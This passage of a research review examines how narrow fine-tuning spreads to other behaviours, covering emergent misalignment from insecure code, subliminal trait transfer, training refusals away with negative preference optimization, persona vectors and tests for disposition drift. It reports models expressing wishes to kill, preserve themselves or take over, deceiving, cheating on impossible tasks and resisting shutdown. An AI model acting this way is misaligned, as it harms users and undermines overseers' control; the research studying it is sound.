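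When a model was taught new facts, training only the last quarter of its layers improved its ability to withhold a fact where it did not belong by 23.8 points over training all layers. But the model also learned far fewer of the facts, 52.1% against 89.6%, so some of the improvement may just reflect weaker learning. Ramnauth and Scassellati leave open whether localized training reduces side effects or only moves them elsewhere, because their tests did not cover unrelated abilities or safety.

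### What carries over to marked spans

The collapse results apply least to feedback. A ROME edit makes one answer nearly certain in a single calculated step, and that answer often contradicts everything else the model has learned about the subject. Feedback usually works through many small gradient steps, drawn from many conversations, and a trainer can penalize drift or stop when something starts to break. Limited fine-tuning, the editing method closest to ordinary training, was the least disruptive when Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues mentioned the edit before the test prompt, though it generalized poorly to paraphrases.

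However, intended changes are harder to tell from spillover with feedback than with a fact edit. Cohen and colleagues could list which facts about Prince's family should change, but there is no such list when someone marks a flattering sentence.

The lessons about testing carry over best. A reviewer might check the trained model on the original business plan, on a differently worded request and on a question about the capital of France. Those are roughly the three usual tests, and ROME did well on them even though models it had edited would say Obama was born in Rome when the prompt mentioned the Louvre. Harder checks would use a business plan that deserves praise, a plan whose author asks for encouragement after a setback, and questions about honesty that call for full sentences rather than a yes or no.

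## Narrow fine-tuning experiments: how far small lessons spread

Researchers who study narrow fine-tuning routinely run harder checks of this kind. They train a model on one narrow type of example, then ask it about topics the examples didn't cover, including its values. Their results therefore provide evidence about the fourth outcome in the flattery case, a change of disposition, which the experiments on marked spans did not measure. These studies are good evidence that a narrow lesson can spread, but nearly all of them train on whole responses and most reward bad behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of a penalty on ten marked tokens.

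### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on programming requests paired with insecure code. The examples contained no threats or talk of power, but the trained model's answers to unrelated questions sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people, a desire to preserve itself or a plan to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and a version of the study later appeared in *Nature*.

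The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight open-ended questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the lesson spread.

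Two controls help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code is not enough to cause the misalignment. In the other control, the answers contained the same vulnerable code, but the request presented it as teaching material, which removed most of the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites this result as the reason that intent rather than content needs explaining.

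The common gradient formula shows why the teaching control is informative. Supervised fine-tuning gives every token of the answer a coefficient of 1, so both datasets raise the probability of the same code by the same rule. They differ in $x$, the request that comes before the code. An assistant that supplies flawed code for a security class is helpful, while one that slips the same flaws into a program for an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious. On this reading, training makes the model more like an assistant that would give that answer to that request.

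If so, a model can learn different lessons from identical marks. When a reviewer highlights the same praise as a fault in two conversations, one about an ordinary plan and one about a brilliant plan, the reviewer is penalizing insincerity in the first and deserved praise in the second.

Later results complicate the intent reading. Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found that even the teaching version left them significantly more misaligned than they were before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the measured rates didn't show which version caused more misalignment. Surface features also matter a good deal. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of training examples while keeping their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into functions in a program.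 This cut the resulting misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that this effect largely disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths of the responses.

Bad intent doesn't seem to be necessary either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues took chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answer to each. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Some of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning on unfamiliar text, whatever its quality. Implied intent probably contributes to the spread, but format, length and further training itself contribute too, and a reviewer doesn't control any of these by highlighting a sentence.

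### Which models, and when in training

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. One model trained on secure code completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" by saying it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, the same model described tracking the person down with a gun.

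To separate the effect of the insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning in general, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect clearly, most of all on a test of deception, where the gap was 23.1 percentage points. The open models varied:

| Model | Parameters | Drop in alignment score, two training runs | Significant in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 and 4.42 | Both runs |
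| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 and 1.21 | Both runs |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 and 2.06 | One run |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 and 2.29 | One run |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 and 1.00 | One run |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | | Neither |

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models can become misaligned too, because the topic of the training data also matters. Qwen 2.5 models showed little misalignment after training on the insecure code, but other researchers made a 7-billion-parameter version misaligned by training it on bad medical advice.

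By the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared, models had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill on average, which is why Schreiber and Goldstein describe the misalignment as a product of overtraining. This suggests that stopping training early might separate the narrow lesson from the broad one.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, give a reason for caution. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject and measured how often the same fault appeared on other subjects. Across models, learning rates and lengths of training, the two rates followed roughly the same curve for each pair of subjects:

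$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Weaker training moved a model back along the curve and reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the lesson.

The two findings may be compatible. Suppose $\alpha$ is −3 and $\beta$ is 1. A model that shows the fault 50% of the time on the training subject then shows it only 0.1% of the time elsewhere, and few tests would notice. At 98% on the training subject, the rate elsewhere is 16%. The broad change would seem to arrive suddenly at the end, even though it had been growing all along. (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues did not test insecure code, so the numbers here are only an illustration.)

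Their result on sycophancy matters more for the reviewer. Unsafe advice was usually less common outside the training topic than within it, but for sycophancy the line was close to $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. A model trained to flatter people who ask legal questions flattered people who asked about money, security or sport about as often. A line fitted on the other models also predicted a new model's sycophancy, accounting for a median of 94% of the variation, against 67% for unsafe advice. If removing sycophancy follows the same curve as teaching it, the reviewer's marks on one kind of conversation would also reduce sycophancy in others. But the researchers did not train sycophancy away or check whether honesty and warmth changed along with it.

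### Bird names

Lessons that involve no bad conduct can spread too. In a second study from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century. They call such cases weird generalization. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists the bird result alongside similar results with city names.

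Each example in that dataset teaches a single name for a single bird, which is about as local as a lesson can be. But an old name is more likely to appear in an old book, along with many other features of old writing. Training can make the name more probable by making the model's bird vocabulary older or by making its whole voice older, and the examples are consistent with both. The reviewer's marks are ambiguous in the same way when the marked sentence is flattering, warm and enthusiastic at once.

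In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on personality questionnaires that psychologists use to measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Training on as few as 36 items produced significant shifts on measures of behaviour beyond the questionnaire. This is less surprising than the bird names result, since questionnaire items describe the trait openly, but it shows that developers can't rely on using few examples to keep a change small.

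### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Someone who read the bird dataset could at least notice that the names were old. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the text shows no sign of the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example with an instruction to love cats.
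2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. A student model trains on those answers.
4. Researchers ask the student about animals.

The student sometimes inherits the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student that trained on continuations of strings like "845, 778, 982" and then wrote a pun about its love of cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and others have found it in small open models.

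Their theoretical explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, and it follows from the inner-product formula. Say the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of gradients of the outputs on that input. If the student takes a step to shrink this difference, with squared error as the loss, its weights move by

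$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Delta\theta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, whatever the input is about. In the two-weight model from earlier, let the trait's gradient and $\delta$ both be (0.6, 0.8), which raises the trait by 1 in the teacher. If the number task has gradient (1, 0), the teacher's numbers shift by 0.6. A student that learns to match them moves by (0.6, 0), which raises the trait by 0.36, about a third of the teacher's increase, even though the student trained only on numbers.

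Researchers disagree about how much of the effect this explains. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the factors one at a time and found transfer between models that did not share initial weights, training data, size or architecture. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to the training method. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes another account, by Blank and colleagues, in which an instruction to the teacher acts much like a vector added to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector. The student's trait can also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), when teachers favoured one colour, their students often became more likely to name a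 related one.

Reviewers can only mark what shows in the text, so any method that relies on marked spans can miss traits that training data passes on without stating them. Cloud and colleagues had filtered out explicit references to the animal, and the model still acquired the preference. Highlighting the flattering sentence therefore doesn't establish that the other 90 tokens are neutral as training data. Methods that train the model to imitate unmarked text could pass on whatever disposition the text's author had, while methods that give unmarked tokens a coefficient of zero prevent transfer through that imitation.

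The risk looks most relevant to methods that use hints. In Cursor's method and *STEPS*, the teacher is a copy of the student given a hint, and subliminal learning appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* studied transfer through a teacher's token probabilities on text the student had written, which is close to the signal these methods use. A hint that lists the available tools probably changes little beyond the next step, but a hint such as "stop trying to please the user" might also change the teacher's disposition, and training could then pass that change to the student through tokens that look unrelated to it. None of these studies tested hints of that kind.

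### Training a refusal away in one domain

The experiments so far trained models to do more of something, whereas a reviewer who marks flattery wants the model to do less of it. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025; published at the ACL conference in 2026) studies something closer to a penalty. The researchers wanted models to stop refusing requests in one domain, as a company might want for a cybersecurity tool, but to keep refusing elsewhere.

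They collected a model's own refusals in the chosen domain and trained against them with negative preference optimization, which is DPO without a preferred response. Let $\rho$ be a refusal's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is then

$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Differentiating this gives every token of the refusal the same coefficient (leaving aside any averaging over length):

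$$c = -\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1 + \rho^{\beta}}$$

The coefficient starts at −1 and moves toward zero as the refusal becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, it is about −0.18 once the refusal is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, so the updates weaken where the squeezing effect would be worst.

The experiments used two models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. Mushtaq and colleagues ran two experiments on each model, one to reduce refusals of cybersecurity requests and the other to reduce refusals in a broader category of unsafe requests, which they call safety. They then measured how often the model refused requests in seven domains. The table shows Mistral's refusal rates in six of these domains, in per cent, with the targeted domain in bold.

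| Mistral | Safety | Cybersecurity | Bias | Medical and legal | Privacy | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 94.0 | 67.0 | 96.5 | 45.8 | 28.0 | 100.0 |
| Penalty on cybersecurity refusals | 64.0 | **6.0** | 94.5 | 39.6 | 28.0 | 99.0 |
| Penalty on safety refusals | **36.6** | 10.0 | 39.5 | 16.7 | 9.5 | 96.5 |
| The same, with examples to preserve other refusals | **40.9** | 69.5 | 56.5 | 26.0 | 18.0 | 94.0 |

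The penalty on safety refusals lowered both safety and cybersecurity refusals by 57 percentage points. In Qwen, both also fell by the same amount, safety refusals from 98% to 18% and cybersecurity refusals from 93% to 13%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by about one point or less, partly because the researchers had picked checkpoints that preserved them. A developer who checked only safety refusals and general ability would have thought the training had changed only what it targeted.

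The effects of the cybersecurity penalty spread much less. In Mistral it mainly affected safety refusals, which fell by 30 points. In Qwen they fell by only 7. Mushtaq and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of the domains before training. Mistral's representation of cybersecurity mostly resembled its representation of safety, which overlapped with those of all the other domains. This pattern matches where the damage occurred, which is suggestive, but two targets are too few to establish a rule.

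For comparison, they also trained models on compliant answers to the same kinds of prompt. In Mistral, teaching compliance on safety requests spread about as widely as penalizing refusals did, and in Qwen it spread further in most domains. Penalizing refusals therefore changed behaviour widely without giving the model bad conduct to imitate. This is the best evidence here that the effects of a purely negative signal can spread, and it suggests that emergent misalignment may also concern people who don't train on harmful examples.

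When Mushtaq and colleagues applied the safety penalty to Qwen using LoRA, the model stopped giving its usual refusals but refused in the form of computer code instead. This is the displacement of probability that theory predicts, and it matches the first of the four results in the flattery case, in which the behaviour persists in different wording. The researchers had to train all the weights to make the model comply.

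The last row of the table shows the results of adding ordinary supervised training on refusals from the other domains. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals recovered completely, but bias refusals regained less than a third of what they had lost. When the researchers added the same refusal training to the compliance training, bias refusals recovered almost completely, to 96.0%. This fits the earlier finding that a penalty works better when the trainer also supplies a replacement, but it is a single comparison, and Qwen recovered only partially under both methods.

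Unlike feedback on a marked span, the training penalized hundreds of whole refusals, never part of an otherwise good response. Refusals in different domains also tend to open with the same stock phrases, so some of the spread between domains may come directly from penalizing those phrases. This can't fully explain the spread, since Mistral still refused toxic requests almost every time. A lower refusal rate is also different from the violent fantasies that the insecure-code models produced, although Mushtaq and colleagues call both emergent misalignment.

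### Lessons that stay closer to home

Some fine-tuning spreads much less. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 ICML study, trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The ideological shift weakened as test questions became less similar in meaning to those conversations, from direct political questions to broader ones about worldview, but it still affected a practical task that measured gender bias. The study also trained models on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. This changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but not to loosely related ones, and did not change the models' behaviour on practical tasks.

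The study concludes that stated preferences carry over into action more readily than beliefs that a model learns as facts. Feedback on a chatbot's manner is presumably more like the study's conversations than its documents. If so, the effects of that feedback may spread further than the factual edits in the previous section suggest.

Distance predicts the spread of emergent misalignment too, provided that one measures it inside the network. Li and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations over the training prompts before any fine-tuning took place. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After training, prompts closer to the average drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the untrained models it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the training. They conclude that emergent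 misalignment is ordinary generalization, and they reject the popular explanation that the model takes on an evil persona. (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known case for that explanation.)

This seems to conflict with the toy models of Awasthi and colleagues, in which spillover could grow with distance, but the difference comes largely from how distance is measured. Li and colleagues used the angle between activations, which ignores their size. In a linear model, that angle determines whether an update affects an input.

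*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models to misbehave in one kind of task, such as tutoring or critiquing, on one subject. The misbehaviour spread readily to the same task on other subjects, but much less to other tasks, even on similar subjects. A reviewer's marks on replies to business plans might therefore affect how a model comments on a poem more than how it responds to a request for a marketing budget.

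### Good conduct spreads too

OpenAI has tried to use the same tendency deliberately. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, each with its own criteria for a good response. For example, when a user asks about a medical trial that the model cited earlier but can't verify, a good response plainly retracts the claim and invents no new citations. These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement-learning run. The comparison model had the same amount of training, all on standard data.

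The trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average score across all 53 rose by 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model only on conversations about health, and it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On one set of impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

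The researchers also kept the mixed conversations but replaced the reward with one for general helpfulness. This produced no significant gain on any of the ten evaluations, whereas the original reward had improved seven. The spread evidently came from what the reward judged, not from the conversations' subject matter. For localized feedback, this suggests that a reviewer's reason for a mark may affect the outcome as much as the mark's position, but only if the reason reaches the training signal, which it doesn't when the reviewer highlights text without explaining why.

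These changes were intended, so they count as generalization, not spillover. The criteria named the traits and the reward covered whole responses, so the experiment doesn't show that correcting one sentence would improve a model's character. It does show that broad change need not be bad. A penalty on flattery might make a model more honest in general, which would please the reviewer, but marking flattery would not show that this had happened.

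### Drift that ordinary tests miss

Researchers can easily miss a change in a model's disposition if they don't know how much their measurements vary by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built a test with known precision. One part asks 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. A typical question offers the model more access or resources than its task needs, and the aligned answer is to decline. Each model takes the whole test twice, and the difference between its two sets of answers shows the size of the noise.

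Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers, subtly harmful answers, or a mixture. Training on the harmful medical answers made one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, somewhat more self-interested. It gave the aligned answer to the self-interest questions 84.5% of the time after training on harmful answers only, compared with 96.6% after training on correct answers only.

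Those figures come from the model's normal mode, in which it reasons before it answers. With reasoning switched off, they were 87.8% and 44.8%. The mixtures also affected the two modes differently:

| Share of harmful advice in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in aligned answers, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in aligned answers, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

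The changes are in percentage points, relative to training on correct advice only. At 75% harmful advice, a test in the default mode would have detected no change, but the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. Kaplan checked whether the model was reasoning its way to selfish conclusions and then hiding them, and found little sign of it. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers. The reasoning seems to override the altered inclination while it is on.

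An average can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven aspects of alignment, the combined score stayed flat because the drift was concentrated in a few of them. Refusals of harmful requests fell even after harmless training. After training on correct medical advice, Qwen with reasoning off refused harmful requests at a rate 31 points lower than the original model, and Llama 3.1 8B at a rate 19 points lower. Kaplan had not planned these refusal comparisons and treats them as exploratory.

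Both models are small, and training on three-quarters harmful advice is a much stronger intervention than a set of marks on flattery. Even so, any developer who applies localized feedback and sees no change in disposition has ruled out a change only in the mode and traits tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a related gap in testing, where the bad behaviour returns only when a prompt resembles the training data.

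### Predicting the side effects

Developers could avoid much of this trouble if they could tell from the training data what else it would change. Ye and colleagues tested whether machine-learning researchers can do this. They used 64 datasets, each known to induce at least one of eight behaviours in a small model, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or speaking as if from the nineteenth century. Participants read examples from a dataset and chose the behaviour they thought it would induce. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, the researchers had 168 predictions from 21 participants.

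Many datasets induced several of the behaviours, so Ye and colleagues accepted any behaviour that a dataset induced as a correct answer. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time under this rule. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, scored 86% on the same datasets.

The model's lead shrinks if the only correct answer is the behaviour each dataset was chosen for. The researchers then score 21% and the model 57%, still far above the 12.5% expected by chance. Much of the difference between the model's two scores comes from one answer, resisting shutdown. The model often gave this answer when it missed the intended behaviour, and two-thirds of the datasets happened to induce it. Training data evidently contains information about its side effects that most experts miss, and larger models were not always better at identifying it.

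Ye and colleagues deliberately included datasets with surprising effects, so these scores probably understate how well people would do on ordinary feedback. Some of the effects were also unstable and did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same data again. This limits any kind of prediction, because a developer who trains one copy of a model on a set of marks and finds no side effect can't be sure that the next copy won't have one.

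## Evidence from inside the model: do traits move together?

If developers knew which traits were linked inside a model, they could predict the side effects of feedback without first training a copy. The best-known proposal is that traits shift together because they belong to the same character. Researchers have started to test what this would imply for a model's activations as well as its answers.

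### The persona hypothesis

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the version used at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A language model first learns to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, so it learns to simulate them. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose responses the user reads. Marks and colleagues predict that each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the example's response to its prompt. This extends the intent reading of the insecure-code experiments to all training.

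One can write this as Bayes' rule, with $x$ as the prompt and $y$ as the response:

$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(\text{character})\; P(y \mid x, \text{character})$$

The probability of a character only measures how well the model's predictions fit that character, so this doesn't require the network to have beliefs about itself.

Marks and colleagues state their prediction for responses that training encourages. The natural extension to a penalty is to replace $P(y \mid x, \text{character})$ with one minus that probability. Suppose the Assistant could be any of three characters. The sincere one praises 90% of excellent plans and 10% of ordinary ones, the flatterer praises 90% of all plans, and the cold one never praises. The sincere and cold characters admit 90% of their mistakes and the flatterer 30%. The sincere character and the flatterer comfort an upset user 90% of the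 time and the cold one 10%. With these invented numbers, identical marks on the flattering sentence teach very different lessons:

| | Before | Penalty after an ordinary plan | Penalty after an excellent plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere character | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Flatterer | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Cold character | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Chance of admitting a mistake | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
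| Chance of comforting an upset user | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

When a reviewer penalizes praise for an ordinary plan, the model mostly learns that the praise was inaccurate. If the plan was excellent, the model learns that warmth is unwelcome. Even the penalty for undeserved praise makes the model less comforting, because a cold character wouldn't have praised the plan either. The reviewer could correct this by also rewarding deserved praise, which a cold character never gives.

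### Arguments from behaviour

Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from how training generalizes. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When a prompt told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues also cite odd remarks, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 referring to "our ancestors" when explaining sugar cravings.

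Models also make mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the network's limited ability to portray the character. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute from behaviour alone, because human-like oddities count as evidence for it and other oddities can be explained as poor portrayal. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the hypothesis is, and leave open whether the network could have goals of its own, apart from the character's.

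Their advice to developers applies directly to feedback. A model told to keep its system prompt secret could claim not to know what the prompt says or decline to reveal it. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is untrue, so they expect training on that answer to make the Assistant more willing to lie.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They write that training even quite narrow behaviour often has "broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might learn from the rule that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person's needs. They use this to argue for cultivating judgment and explaining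 rules instead of imposing them without reasons.

This is an argument, and its example has not been measured. To test it, researchers could train one copy of a model on referrals that suit the person and another on the same number that don't, using the same wording in both. If Askell and colleagues are right, the second copy should become more self-protective in other tasks, for instance by adding unnecessary disclaimers to its coding advice.

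### Finding a trait in the activations

If training makes the Assistant more like some character, the network's activations should change accordingly. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to compute one:

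1. Instruct the model to answer a set of questions with the trait, for example as an evil assistant. Keep the answers in which a judge model finds the trait.
2. Collect answers with the opposite trait in the same way.
3. Run the model on both sets and average its activations over all the response tokens, separately for each layer.
4. Subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

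If the averages at some layer are (3, 1) for evil answers and (1, 1) for the others, the vector is the difference, (2, 0), and only the first coordinate represents the trait. Adding a multiple of the vector while the model writes elicits the trait, and subtracting it suppresses it.

Chen and colleagues reported that how far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector predicted how strongly the model showed that trait afterwards. They also used the vectors to screen data before training, by measuring how far the training responses lie along a vector compared with the model's own responses to the same prompts. For example, if the training responses average 2.5 and the model's own average 1, training will probably strengthen the trait. A reviewer who had rewritten a thousand flattering openings could run this check for warmth and honesty, but the check can't flag a trait without a vector.

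The same vectors respond to instructions, to examples in a prompt and to training data. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning works much like an instruction to play a character. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that as student models trained on number sequences from a teacher with a trait, their activations grew steadily more similar to the teacher's trait direction. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

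*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how likely models were to name particular animals, and found that these probabilities drifted even when the training data came from a teacher with no preference. Animals that were more likely at the start fluctuated more. Anyone looking for a change in warmth after training on marks would therefore need a second copy of the model for comparison, trained for as long on neutral data.

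### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Persona vectors require researchers to choose a trait in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers instead searched for whatever had changed most in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrote each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million.

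The researchers measured each feature's average activity on prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, before and after fine-tuning, and used the change to pick 1,000 candidates. They then added each candidate to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and chose the ten with the strongest effects. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models' activations reduced their misalignment.

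In ordinary text, the most powerful feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the toxic persona. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. According to the researchers, a model learns such characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them because they make that advice more probable, so the model also takes on the characters' other behaviour.

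An increase in the toxic-persona feature's activity separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones, but the researchers had selected the feature partly by studying some of the same models. Mixtures of good and bad data provide stronger evidence. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model's answers still showed no misalignment in tests. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A model that had learned to cheat on programming problems also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but its toxic-persona feature was more active and it showed more deception on other tests.

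But the traits didn't all move together. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of misbehaviour.

The researchers largely reversed the insecure-code model's misalignment with only 35 further training steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But even after longer training, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code. It had lost most of its broad misalignment but kept more of its habit of writing insecure code, so the two can evidently change separately.

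### Adding the trait during training

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventing an unwanted trait by adding its vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. A one-dimensional example shows how adding the trait can help prevent it. Suppose a model's activation along the evil direction is 1, but the model would fit the training text best if the activation were 3.

| Added during training | Activation the model learns | Total during training | Activation once the addition is removed |
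| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| +2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| +3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

If 2 is added along the evil direction during training, the model already fits the text, so learning the text doesn't require moving the model further in that direction. Adding 3 leaves the model less evil than it began. Subtracting the vector backfires, because training compensates by moving the model further toward evil.

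Grant and colleagues found that the training signal in Qwen2.5-7B behaved roughly as in the example. It pushed activations towards the evil direction without the vector and away from it with the vector. Forcing the sign of that push changed how much of the trait the model learned. However, removing the push weakened the vector's protection but did not eliminate it, so the example is incomplete.

They also tested whether the vector blocked more than the evil, using evil answers written entirely in capital letters. A perfectly selective method would block the evil and let the model learn the capitals. On a scale from 0 to 100, the evil score after training was 91.9 without the vector and 37.5 with it, but the share of text in capitals also fell, from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering blocked nearly all of the evil and the capitals too. The protection depended on the vector's direction. In a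 separate run, a sycophancy vector of the same length left 95% of the evil in place, which suggests that the two traits don't simply rise and fall together.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether the method affects refusals. They trained three models on data showing hallucination (making things up) or sycophancy, with and without the matching vector. The table shows how often attempts to get harmful help succeeded, first without steering and then with the strongest steering they tried.

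| Model | Hallucination data | Sycophancy data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination, which stayed at 70% or higher in every model. Training on made-up facts seems to have badly damaged refusals, and the vector prevented much of that damage. This is evidence that hallucination and refusal are linked, although they look unrelated.

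Sycophancy is closer to the reviewer's problem, but its side effects were smaller and harder to interpret. On a second safety test, the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%, although the table shows no change for that model. General-knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points within each set of runs, so they did not reveal the side effects. Tang and colleagues trained only one model per setting, which makes the small differences unreliable.

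### The same data, a different training method

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that the effect of training on insecure code depended heavily on how the weights were updated. If such training works by supplying evidence about the Assistant's character, the update method should not matter, because the evidence is the same. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 insecure programs, using either LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. The rank of a LoRA update limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in. The last column gives the cosine between the shift in the model's activations and a misaligned-persona direction, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite.

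| Training | Misaligned answers | Movement towards the persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
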